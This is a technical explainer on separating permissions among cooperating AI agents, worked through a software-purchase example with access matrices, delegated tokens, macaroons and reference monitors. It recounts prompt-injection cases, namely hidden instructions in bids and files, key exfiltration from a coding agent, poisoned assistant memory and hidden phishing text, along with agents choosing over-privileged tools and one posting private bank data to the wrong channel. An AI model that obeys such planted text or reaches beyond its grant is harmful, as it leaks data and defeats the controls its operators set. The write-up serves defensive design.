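# Separating permissions among AI agents that hand work to one another without sharing full context

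## What separated agents are and what the separation should prevent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, under its own instructions and permissions. A tool is any function outside the model that it can call, such as a mail search, a database query or a payment form. The model writes a tool call as text, ordinary software runs the call, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model calling tools in a loop on a person's behalf.

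Giving one agent access to everything a company owns is convenient but dangerous, so organisations increasingly split the work among several agents, such as one for legal matters, one for finance and one for procurement, and let each read different data. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a handoff, one agent passes a task and some information to another, whether or not the first waits for a result. It is difficult to give the recipient enough information to do its part and no more.

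### One purchase, four agents

For example, a company buying software has received bids of 455,000, 480,000 and 510,000 euros from three suppliers. The procurement agent reads the bids and writes to the suppliers. The finance agent reads the 500,000-euro budget ceiling and the bank details. The legal agent reads the draft contract and the privileged advice, which is confidential advice from the company's lawyers that the law generally shields from the other side. An orchestrator coordinates the three agents.

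Every bidder could profit from knowing the ceiling. The supplier bidding 455,000 euros would learn that it could raise its bid by 45,000, and the one bidding 510,000 could cut its bid by just 10,000 and no further.

Each agent works under a grant, which is a record of what a named agent may do, with which data, for what purpose and to which destinations. When one agent delegates part of its grant to another, the new grant may be narrower than its parent but never wider, a rule known as attenuation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Reading a record, passing it to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent and delivering the result each involve a separate decision. Permission for one step does not establish permission for the next, so a grant to read a record does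 not authorize an agent to send it. Every such step crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties with different permissions or reliability.

### Why a shared context window undoes separate permissions

A context window is all the text a model can use when it produces its next output. It holds the agent's instructions, the task, the documents the agent has opened and the results of its tool calls, in one sequence.

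Suppose the company builds its specialists as three roles in a single conversation, and only the finance role has the credentials to open the budget file. When it opens the file, the budget ceiling of 500,000 enters the conversation. From then on, the procurement role can see the ceiling when it writes to suppliers, even though it has no permission to open the file.

Nothing inside the model keeps the figure out of the letters it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, explains that language models take in trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and mix all of it. Each document may arrive with a label recording how sensitive or trustworthy it is, but after the mixing it is hard to say which source shaped which part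 of the output. The ceiling can appear in a letter, or it can influence the letter without appearing. For example, the procurement role might ask the highest bidder to come down by two per cent, which would bring the bid to 499,800 euros.

The underlying worry predates language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) warned that every mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information between them, and advised designers to keep such mechanisms to a minimum. A context window shared between agents is a very wide path, because each agent can read everything in it.

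Instructing the agent never to reveal the ceiling is easy and probably helps, but it doesn't enforce the rule. An instruction in a prompt can hardly give a stronger guarantee than training, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. If a model acting as gatekeeper refuses 99 per cent of improper requests, an attacker can look for the one per cent it lets through.

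Enforcement has to happen outside the model. Either the figure never enters the context window, or a reference monitor, a program that checks every protected action before it takes effect, blocks any message that would contain the figure. Keeping the figure out is more reliable where the work allows it, because a monitor has to cover every sink, meaning any destination to which an agent can send data, such as an email address, a shared memory or another agent. Sinks are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ran one network-testing command without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address it was testing, and the routine lookup of that address delivered the keys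 to the attacker.

A design therefore starts with separate context windows, but these aren't enough, because every handoff copies text from one window into another.

### Two dangers

Over-disclosure is an agent passing on more than the recipient's task requires, with or without an attacker. Suppose the procurement agent, which writes to suppliers, asks the finance agent whether 480,000 euros is affordable. "Yes" would be enough. If the finance agent answers "Yes, with 20,000 euros to spare," the procurement agent can work out that the ceiling is 500,000 euros.

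In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. In the purchase, these would likely arrive in a bid, which a supplier writes and the procurement agent has to read. An annex could contain a buried instruction to get the ceiling from finance and include it in the reply. Telling agents to ignore every instruction they read would break useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation also changes what an agent does, as it should. They distinguish a harmful injection from a sensible adjustment by where the text came from and how much it changes the agent's behavior.

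Defences against one danger may do nothing about the other. A filter that catches hidden instructions in bids won't stop the finance agent from being over-obliging, but restricting that agent to yes-or-no answers limits the damage from both. This is a good reason to state requirements by outcome, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does. A prohibited flow of data should fail whether an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective caused it.

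Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use. Confidentiality is protection against the first, and integrity is protection against the second. They observed that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. For example, a supplier whose hidden text gets its 510,000-euro bid recorded as 450,000 corrupts the award without learning any secret.

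Over-disclosure damages confidentiality. Prompt injection first damages integrity, by changing what the agent is trying to do, and often then exposes confidential data. An attack on ChatGPT's macOS application, also described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, followed this pattern. Text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the application's stored memories of the user. The application then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the data. A defence that checked only for outgoing secrets would have missed the planting of the instructions, because the attacker was not yet reading any data.

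### Three things that "trusting" an agent can mean

Trusting the finance agent can mean letting it see certain data, letting it give instructions to other agents, or believing what it reports. Someone can grant one of these kinds of trust without the others. The finance agent has to see the bank details, but that doesn't entitle it to tell the legal agent to drop a clause. Its reports are useful on whether a price fits the budget but not on liability.

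Suppliers are an even clearer case. The company shows them very little and takes no instructions from them, yet it relies on their bids for the prices they offer, because nobody else could know those better. The procurement agent is in nearly the opposite position. It can see all three bids, but other agents have reason to check its summaries because it reads text that outsiders wrote to influence it.

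Zhou and Zhang separate sources similarly. A retrieved document can supply facts for a report, a trusted directory can establish that Alice is the partner contact the grant permits, and a designated approver can authorise a release. If the document also contains a request to copy in Bob, that request is a proposal to widen the disclosure, which the document cannot authorise.

Restricting the format of a source's answer isn't enough either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source can only answer yes or no to whether a draft has approval for external release. The answer carries almost no information, but a yes can still lead the system to send a confidential file outside the company. Before acting on the answer, the system has to know whether the source had the authority to decide. Similarly, when the legal agent tells an orchestrator "approved," that can cover the contract wording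 but not the payment, which the legal agent has no authority to approve.

### Five older principles

Least privilege is the most familiar principle. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. With agents, the job is not fixed in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It needs to reach that page and write in the comment box, and needs nothing else on the site, but nobody could have written that policy before hearing the request. A standing role such as "finance agent" therefore only roughly approximates least privilege for any particular task.

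Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that the main concern in commercial systems is keeping records correct, and that one safeguard is to divide a transaction so that no single person can complete it. In one of their examples, different people authorise a purchase order, record the delivery and authorise the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended a lock with two keys held by different people, so that deceiving one of them is not enough to open it. Separation relies on two people having to conspire to get around it, but two agents that run on the same model and read the same doctored bid could fail in the same way without conspiring.

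A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from both its own permission and the user who ran it, and had no way to keep the two apart. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token that the user had supplied.

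A finance agent that answers a supplier's question, relayed by procurement, is in the same position as Hardy's compiler because it uses its own access to the budget to answer a question from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks language models are a harder case. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable" because engineers can repair a conventional deputy but cannot fully repair this one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's reasoning that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and asking whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all.

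Conflict-of-interest walls come from finance firms, where an analyst who has seen one oil company's plans may not advise its rival. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned this practice into rules. The policy groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A person may choose any company in a class, but after opening its files may not open those of its competitors. Permission therefore depends on what the reader has already read. This suits agents fairly well, because what an agent has read stays in its context window until something removes it. The policy restricts writing as well as reading. Otherwise, if one analyst could read Oil Company A and a bank, and another could read Oil Company B and the same bank, the first could copy A's figures into the bank's file for the second to read. The policy also attaches the reading history to the human user,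 who could otherwise collect both sides by running two programs. An orchestrator that sends one agent to each rival and takes back both full reports has collected both sides in the same way.

Privacy as appropriate flow is the principle least tied to computing. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed, with public surveillance in mind, that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) attributes people's unease to inappropriate flows, while other accounts attribute it to lost secrecy or control. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau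 may send the applicant's credit report to the bank because the applicant has signed a waiver. Sending the same report without the waiver, or to a different recipient, may be a violation. The theory is about personal information, which a budget ceiling isn't, but the same parameters can describe how the ceiling flows. Finance may send it to the managers who set it but not to procurement. A designer needs to know who may receive the ceiling, and the label "secret" doesn't specify that.

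### What each agent must not learn

Applied to the purchase, these ideas give each agent a list of things to keep out of its window.

| Agent | Must not learn | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The ceiling, the bank details, the privileged advice | It writes to suppliers, so anything in its window is one message away from them. The ceiling would let them raise their prices, and the advice would show them where the company's lawyers see weaknesses. |
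| Finance | The full text of the bids, the privileged advice | It needs a price to compare with the ceiling. The bids would put outsiders' words in the same window as the bank details. |
| Legal | The ceiling, the bank details, the losing bids | It works on a contract that the winning supplier will read, and a stray figure there is hard to take back. |
| Orchestrator | The ceiling, the bank details, the privileged advice, the full text of the bids | It exchanges messages with all three agents, so a secret that reaches it can reach any of them, and so can a hidden instruction. |

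The orchestrator can run the purchase knowing only which bids are complete, whether the preferred price fits the budget and whether the contract is ready to sign. It may be tempting to relax the orchestrator's row because it coordinates the other agents, but giving it full context would recreate the single shared conversation.

Dividing permissions among these four agents cannot keep each supplier's bid confidential from the other two, because the procurement agent reads all three bids and writes to all three suppliers. Under Brewer and Nash's rule, it could open only one bid. Covering all three would take three separate readers, and someone would still have to compare the bids. Brewer and Nash allow comparison through sanitised information, disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, but they concede that this works only when there is enough data to prevent a reader from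 working backwards to the source. Three prices from three known bidders are very little data. The company therefore lets one agent read all the bids and has to protect them by checking each letter before it goes out.

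## Choosing which agents to separate and what each may read

The split into procurement, finance and legal agents follows the company's existing departments, but departments are a poor guide to some of the permissions, and many systems have no such pattern to follow. A designer can instead list the data, tools and sinks, find the combinations that no single agent should hold, group the rest into agents, and record the result in an access matrix, a table of what each agent may do with each item.

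### Listing data, tools and sinks

The data list needs a separate entry for anything that could have its own set of readers. "The bids" is too broad an entry, because finance needs only one price from them. The designer also notes who wrote the data in each entry, since a supplier's text can carry hidden instructions and a figure from the company's own budget file probably can't.

For each tool, the designer records what a call can read, change and send out. A web search sends its query outside the company, so the search tool is a sink as well as a way of reading. The network-testing command that leaked keys from Claude Code was a sink of the same kind. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues for applying the same outbound controls to web browsing, messaging, email and shell commands, because an attacker who finds one channel restricted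 can use another. In the purchase, the sinks are the three suppliers' mailboxes, the payment system and every other agent.

### Combinations to keep apart

An agent can leak private data on an outsider's instructions if it reads that data, takes in text from outsiders and can send messages out of the company. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without outside text the attacker cannot instruct the agent, and without an outward channel the data stays inside. But even without outside text, an agent can still disclose more than it should.

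Separation of duties also means that no agent should both approve a payment and make it. Letting one agent change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier is just as dangerous. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes phishing emails containing text that software can read but people cannot see. In one, the hidden text told a summarising assistant to add a fake priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. An agent that could both edit the details and pay the supplier would complete the fraud alone.

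For this test, agents that exchange unrestricted text count as one agent, so checking each one alone isn't enough. Suppose finance answers any question from procurement in free text. Together, the two agents have access to private data, text from outside and a way to send messages out. An instruction hidden in a bid can then pass through procurement to finance and get the ceiling included in a letter. Limiting finance to yes-or-no answers makes it a separate agent for practical purposes. Which agents can reach which others also determines how far a sensitivity label spreads.

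A designer can also make permission depend on what an agent has already done, as Brewer and Nash did for analysts. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps a session's history and rejects any action that would complete a prohibited combination. Its guarantee assumes that someone has written adequate restrictions and that the system decides on actions one at a time. History-based permission suits an agent whose work varies from day to day better than it suits the purchase. Every purchase needs both the ceiling and the bids, so an agent that had opened one would always be denied the other.

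### Department, task or sensitivity

Many groupings are still possible once the dangerous combinations are separated. The easiest is by department, because the permissions already exist and someone is already responsible for them. This is role-based access control, which became standard in the 1990s and attaches permissions to a job function. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) says this assumes that code running under a role behaves as the role requires. An agent might not, because it decides what the role involves each time it makes a plan. A department's permissions also cover what all its jobs need, so a finance agent with all of them could read every budget in the company, and could probably both approve and make payments.

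Boundaries can instead follow tasks. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five agents on one accounting team at SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. One checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, another verifies contract details and generates invoices, and the other three handle billing support, cash applications and collections. Dividing by department would have given all this work to one agent. Task boundaries come closer to least privilege, but agents may still share documents, as two of these five do with the contracts. They also create more handoffs, and each handoff can lose information the next agent needs.

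Separating agents by the sensitivity of what they read comes from military practice, where a document's classification decides who may read it. Under this rule, the agent that reads confidential material never writes to outsiders. But the ceiling, the bank details and the privileged advice are all confidential, so they would end up in one context window although no task needs all three. The bids fit even worse because they are both confidential and untrustworthy, which a single scale of sensitivity can't represent.

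The three are more useful together. Sensitivity and authorship determine what must be kept separate, the task determines what each agent reads, and someone in the department answers for the access granted. The agents in the purchase are named after departments, but the finance agent reads only one budget, and only for that purchase.

### The access matrix for the purchase

The access matrix dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Wei and Xiong credit it to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn and to Butler Lampson. Each entry names a subject (who), an object (what) and a right (which operation). Here the agents are the subjects, and the objects include sinks because sending is an operation.

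| Data or sink | Procurement | Finance | Legal | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing bids | read | no | no | no |
| Winning bid | read | no | read | no |
| Preferred price | write | read | read | no |
| Budget ceiling | no | read | no | no |
| Bank details | no | read | no | no |
| Draft contract | no | no | read, write | no |
| Privileged advice | no | no | read | no |
| Status record: bids complete, price fits, contract ready | read, write own entry | read, write own entry | read, write own entry | read |
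| Task assignments | read | read | read | create |
| Letters to suppliers | create, after a check | no | no | no |
| Payment | no | prepare | no | no |

The procurement agent writes to suppliers, so it can't read the ceiling, the bank details or the privileged advice. It can't read the draft contract either, because early drafts can show which concessions the lawyers were willing to make. It also can't prepare payments, because hidden text in a bid could steer it towards one supplier, and it shouldn't then be able to pay that supplier.

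The finance agent sees only the price from what suppliers send, so suppliers' text doesn't reach an agent that can read the bank details. It doesn't need the contract or the lawyers' advice to do its work. It can't write to suppliers because it knows the price ceiling. It can read the bank details but not edit them, and a manager releases every payment it prepares.

The legal agent reads the winning bid because the contract has to match it. It doesn't need the losing bids, the ceiling or the bank details, since they don't affect the wording. It can't write to suppliers because it has read the privileged advice, so a manager signs the finished contract and sends it. The legal agent also has no authority over payments.

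The orchestrator reads only the status record and doesn't see even the preferred price. It can't write to the record, because it could then mark a contract as ready when no lawyer's agent had finished it. It also can't send letters or prepare payments, because it could then bypass the agents it directs to do those tasks.

One column, procurement, breaks the rule about combinations because the agent's job requires it to read private information, read text written by outsiders (the bids are both), and write to outsiders. The check on its letters is meant to limit what it can send out. It's better to record an exception like this in the cell than to leave someone to discover it later.

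A matrix also can't express a limit that several agents share. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent authorised to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Similarly, if the company ran two finance agents, "prepare" in both columns could result in two payments for one contract. The limit has to be kept in a shared record outside the agents, and checking what remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step.

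### Choosing the plan before the permissions

Every cell in the matrix assumes a plan for doing the work, and Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with choosing that plan. The assistant in their report example can process the approved records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose either plan would produce a good enough report. The second plan may still need every one of its permissions, so a tool that strips out unneeded permissions would remove nothing, and the assistant would have far more access than the report required.

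They state the condition formally. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions available under the current grant. The planner looks for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

The plan has to be good enough and need only the access already granted. In the purchase example, procurement could find out whether the preferred price is within the ceiling by opening the budget file and comparing the two itself, or by sending the price to finance and receiving a yes or no. Only the second option meets the condition, because the first needs read access to the ceiling, which procurement hasn't been granted.

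If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a narrow extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. Sometimes several plans qualify and none is clearly the least intrusive, for example when one needs sensitive local access and another discloses data to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the options with their trade-offs. A planner may also have to look at some resources before it can tell what each plan needs, so they propose authorising limited exploration first and then authorising execution separately.

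Left to choose for themselves, agents often take more power than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives this an exact definition for tools. Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $\mathcal{U}_i(x)$ be the tools that are sufficient for task $x$ and that the agent has not yet ruled out by step $i$. Choosing tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

$$p(t_h) > \min_{t \in \mathcal{U}_i(x)} p(t).$$

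The definition covers an agent that chooses a tool more powerful than the weakest one that could do the job, whether it does so at once or after a temporary failure unrelated to privilege, such as a timeout.

Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this with eight models on 544 scenarios. Showing the privilege level in each tool's description cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, though, the information mainly delayed the move to a stronger tool until the agent had tried the standard ones. Such a late move no longer counts as over-privileged under the definition, but in the purchase, procurement would still open the budget file, so the file has to be out of its reach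 whichever tool it prefers.

### Turning the matrix into a check on each call

Ordinary software doesn't link a particular tool call to a permission such as "read the ceiling". *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework that does. Each application describes its resources as a tree, in which a parent includes everything below it. A calendar might have years, then months, then days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading everything in January 2026. Permission for one action never grants another, so an agent with only that permission can't delete anything in January.

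When an agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and passes its name and arguments to a permission function supplied by the application. The function returns permissions sufficient for the call. AC4A then subtracts each permission the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if an agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February and the permission function rounds up to whole months, the call needs permission for both months. If the agent has permission only for January, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for February is missing.

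The same method could enforce a row of the purchase matrix. If each bid is a node with its price as a child, finance can have permission to read only the preferred bid's price. A call that fetches the whole bid would then fail, because it needs permission for the parent node.

The check depends on an accurate mapping from calls to permissions. If a calendar's permission function reports January for a call that actually reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and has no independent way to detect the error. For calls that nobody has mapped, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions, so that most agents fail the check. On web pages, however, anything that matches no rule stays visible by default, because most of a page is headings and navigation. A sensitive figure that the rules overlooked would therefore be visible too. The check also cannot stop inference. An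 agent that may see only this week's events can learn about next week from a meeting marked as weekly.

When AC4A refuses a request, it can tell the agent to ask the user for permission or to look for another way. It also has a mode in which a language model writes the missing permission and grants it automatically, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure. In a separated system, each refusal in this mode would lead to a new grant, gradually removing the restrictions set in the matrix.

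### The agent's own identity or the user's

Heaton, linking to a Business Insider report, retells a case from October 2026 that shows how separate agents can still act as one. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to write a monthly report on his personal finances. The agent had read-only access to his bank accounts, and Mac had told it to send the report only to a group chat for his agents, named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack, the workplace messaging service.

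Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that they also shared one cloud computer. The leak did not involve an attack. The read-only limit worked, in that no money moved, but only an instruction and a name that resembled another name limited where the report could go. A grant that listed one permitted destination by its unique identifier would have stopped the post.

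*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac as saying that the agent posted "As me". When an agent uses a person's login, the service applies that person's permissions, so Mac's agent could post in the channel because Mac could. Four agents that all act as the same manager can each read whatever the manager can read, so the access matrix is not enforced. Wei and Xiong call an agent with a user's credential a confused deputy whose judgement is itself generated. Sharing a login also makes it harder to tell from the record who did what. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts, which would be unnecessary if the agents signed in under their own names.

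If each agent has its own account, a service can block the finance agent from a channel that its owner is allowed to use. An administrator can also see in the log which agent acted, and can shut out one agent without locking out a person. But an agent may then have more access than the person making the request, so a junior buyer who isn't allowed to see the ceiling could ask the finance agent for it.

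One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent's grant and the requester's own rights permit it. Zhou and Zhang's definition of a grant has a similar effect, because a grant passes on part of the user's authority and stays within the organisation's policy. Credentials that narrow with each delegation can apply such a limit further down the chain. In the purchase, however, the rule is too strict, because the buyer isn't allowed to read the ceiling but finance has to read it to answer the buyer's question. Finance therefore needs to use its own identity for that one read, and its answer must be limited to yes or no. Someone with authority over the ceiling must already have agreed to release that much information.

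Agents often get the user's identity by default. Heaton lists the usual ways this happens: a consent screen with an Allow button, saved passwords, a long-lived access key, or running on the person's laptop. By default, a user can give an app access to their own mailbox, according to Microsoft documentation that Heaton quotes. A company that wants its agents to have separate accounts has to change that setting, or employees can undo the separation by clicking Allow.

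### What else the agents must not share

Even when agents have separate prompts and accounts, the software around the model decides what text goes into each context window. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this software in 12 agent programs, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It sorts the sources of text by whether they apply to one session, one project folder, or everything a person runs on the computer.

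The widest scope, the user's home folder, makes separation hardest. Agents typically load memory files from it at every launch, and nine of the 12 programs also load skills, which are reusable instruction files, from the same folder within it. If the finance and procurement agents run under one computer account, and finance saves a note about the 500,000-euro ceiling in a memory file that both load, procurement will start its next session with the figure in its context window. A faulty or malicious skill would reach both agents in the same way.

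Even a file that an agent can't open may reveal information through its name. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add the names of files in the working folder to the context, so a file named "software-budget-500k" would reveal the budget ceiling to any agent started there. At launch, Claude Code reads the five latest commit messages, the notes people attach to changes in a shared code project. Kimi CLI passes recent commits to a helper agent that it starts for exploring files. A new context window can therefore already contain information. Codex and Gemini CLI have since released new versions in response to the attacks that Li and colleagues reported, but a designer still has to find out what each program loads.

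Temporary data needs the same care. Pirch and colleagues distinguish persistent state, such as credentials and memory, from state that a system could delete after each task, such as session history, tool outputs and logs. This temporary state can still be sensitive, and a memory update can make it permanent. All four agent programs they examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. For systems that serve several users, they call for a separate session cache and workspace for each user. Agents with different permissions also need separate caches and workspaces. If a cache matches finance's budget lookup only by the wording of the question, procurement can ask the same question and receive finance's answer without a permission check.

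For the purchase, each agent gets its own operating-system account or isolated container, with its own credentials, home folder, working files, memory and cache. Agents can write to the logs but not read them, because a complete log of the purchase contains the ceiling, the bids and the advice together. Only skills are worth sharing, since all four agents may need the same house rules. Skills can come from a common folder if a person reviews every change and no agent can write to it.

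## Delegating a task without passing on too much authority

The access matrix sets the most that each agent may do during the purchase. When the orchestrator asks the legal agent to check the contract, that task requires less authority than the matrix allows, and only temporarily. The handoff must therefore include authority in a form that software can check. This can be a copied credential, an exchanged token, a macaroon or an entry in a reference monitor's table, which differ in the restrictions they can express.

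### Copied credentials

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that it should allow a request, such as a password or an access token. Many tokens agents carry are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The easiest way to delegate is to give the next agent a copy of the token.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They found that none restricts a delegated agent by default, so developers have to add restrictions themselves. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software for this purpose.

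A copied token contains no information about the task and, like a shared login, gives every agent that holds it all of its owner's permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked agent holding a copied token could take all 8,100, while one holding a token narrowed to its task could take an average of 1.5. These figures follow from how they built the simulation, but they illustrate how the possible damage from a copied token grows as a company adds systems, even when the task is small.

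According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, systems that support only one step of delegation make people more likely to paste their own token into an agent's prompt, which degrades the audit trail. The token is then in the agent's context window, and a careless handoff can pass it to another agent like any other text.

### Token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind the consent screens that let one application use an account in another. With its token-exchange extension, an agent exchanges its token at an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, for a new one for the next agent. The new token can expire sooner, work at only one service and have a narrower scope (a named permission such as "read contracts"). In the purchase, the orchestrator could obtain a token that lets the legal agent read contracts for an hour.

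The orchestrator can't narrow a token by itself, because only the server can issue the new one. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds that every organisation needs its own server, and that one organisation's services can't verify another's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. Scopes also tend to be coarse. A scope such as "read contracts" doesn't specify which contract, for what purpose or where the text may go afterwards.

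Researchers disagree about whether token exchange preserves the history of a delegation. Prakash writes that the new token carries no record of the original chain, while Dantuluri and Sundi write that it does. The standard has an optional field that names the acting party and can nest earlier acting parties inside it, so a company has the history only if its server fills in the field.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) also uses a central server, but to control which agents may contact one another. Each user registers their agents with the server, called the Provider, and writes a contact policy for each. An agent that satisfies the policy receives a one-time key. It presents the key to the agent it is contacting, which replies with an access token that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The company could let the orchestrator send the legal agent ten requests and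 let procurement send it none. SAGA doesn't restrict what an agent can ask for in a permitted request, though. One of the eight attacks the paper considers is a hostile agent with a valid token, which can continue its attack until the token runs out.

### Macaroons and signed chains

A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Researchers, mostly at Google, introduced it in 2014. Each added restriction is called a caveat. The issuer has a secret key $k$ and computes a short code from the key and the token's identifier. Every caveat $c_i$ then replaces the code with a new one:

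$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathit{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i).$$

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. To add the caveat "only this draft contract", the orchestrator computes a new code with the old code as the key and the caveat as the message. It hands over the new code but not the old one. The legal agent can add caveats in the same way, but it can't remove the orchestrator's caveat, because that would require the old code, which it can't recover. The service that receives the macaroon repeats the whole calculation from $k$, compares the result with the code it was given and checks that every caveat is satisfied.

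This enforces attenuation without contacting a server. A caveat can set any condition that the service checking it can interpret. The weakness is that every such service must hold $k$, and as Prakash points out, a service that can verify macaroons can also forge them.

AIP, Prakash's own protocol, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can verify but only the key's owner can produce. Each delegation appends a signed block that names both agents, lists the narrower permissions and gives the reason for the delegation. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens missed two kinds, delegating too many times and leaving the reason blank, because they have no field for either. AIP mostly relies on tokens expiring within an hour rather than on revoking them, so if the company cancelled the purchase, the legal agent could keep working until its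 token expired.

CAPMAS, a system that Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher proposed in 2026, also chooses which permissions to grant. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects them by how well their meaning matches the task, then issues them as macaroons. The selection may depend on a model, which could choose more permissions than the task needs. The macaroons guarantee only that later agents in the chain don't get more permissions than were first issued.

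### A grant that a monitor checks

Instead of putting the restrictions in a token, a system can keep them in a table outside the agents and give each agent a reference to its own entry. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor that works this way. A trusted program called the adapter turns the user's request into a first grant. Agents then propose actions, and the monitor looks up the grant and allows or refuses each one. A grant has seven fields:

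$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle.$$

Suppose the orchestrator asks the legal agent to check the draft contract against the winning bid. Their grants could look like this:

| Field | Orchestrator | Legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder, $h$ | orchestrator | legal agent |
| Purpose, $p$ | purchase/contract | purchase/contract/check |
| Labels of the data it may handle, $L$ | winning bid, preferred price, draft contract, privileged advice | the same |
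| Operations, $O$ | read, write, delegate | read, write |
| Sinks, $S$ | contract file, status record, legal agent | contract file, status record |
| Further handoffs allowed, $d$ | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked, $r$ | no | no |

Each proposed action has an actor $h_a$, a purpose $p_a$, an operation $o_a$, a sink $s_a$ and the labels $L_a$ of the data it would move. The monitor allows it only if

$$h_a = h,\quad p_a \preceq p,\quad o_a \in O,\quad L_a \subseteq L,\quad s_a \in S,$$

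and if nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it. The symbol $\preceq$ means that one purpose is the same as another or falls under it, as purchase/contract/check falls under purchase/contract.

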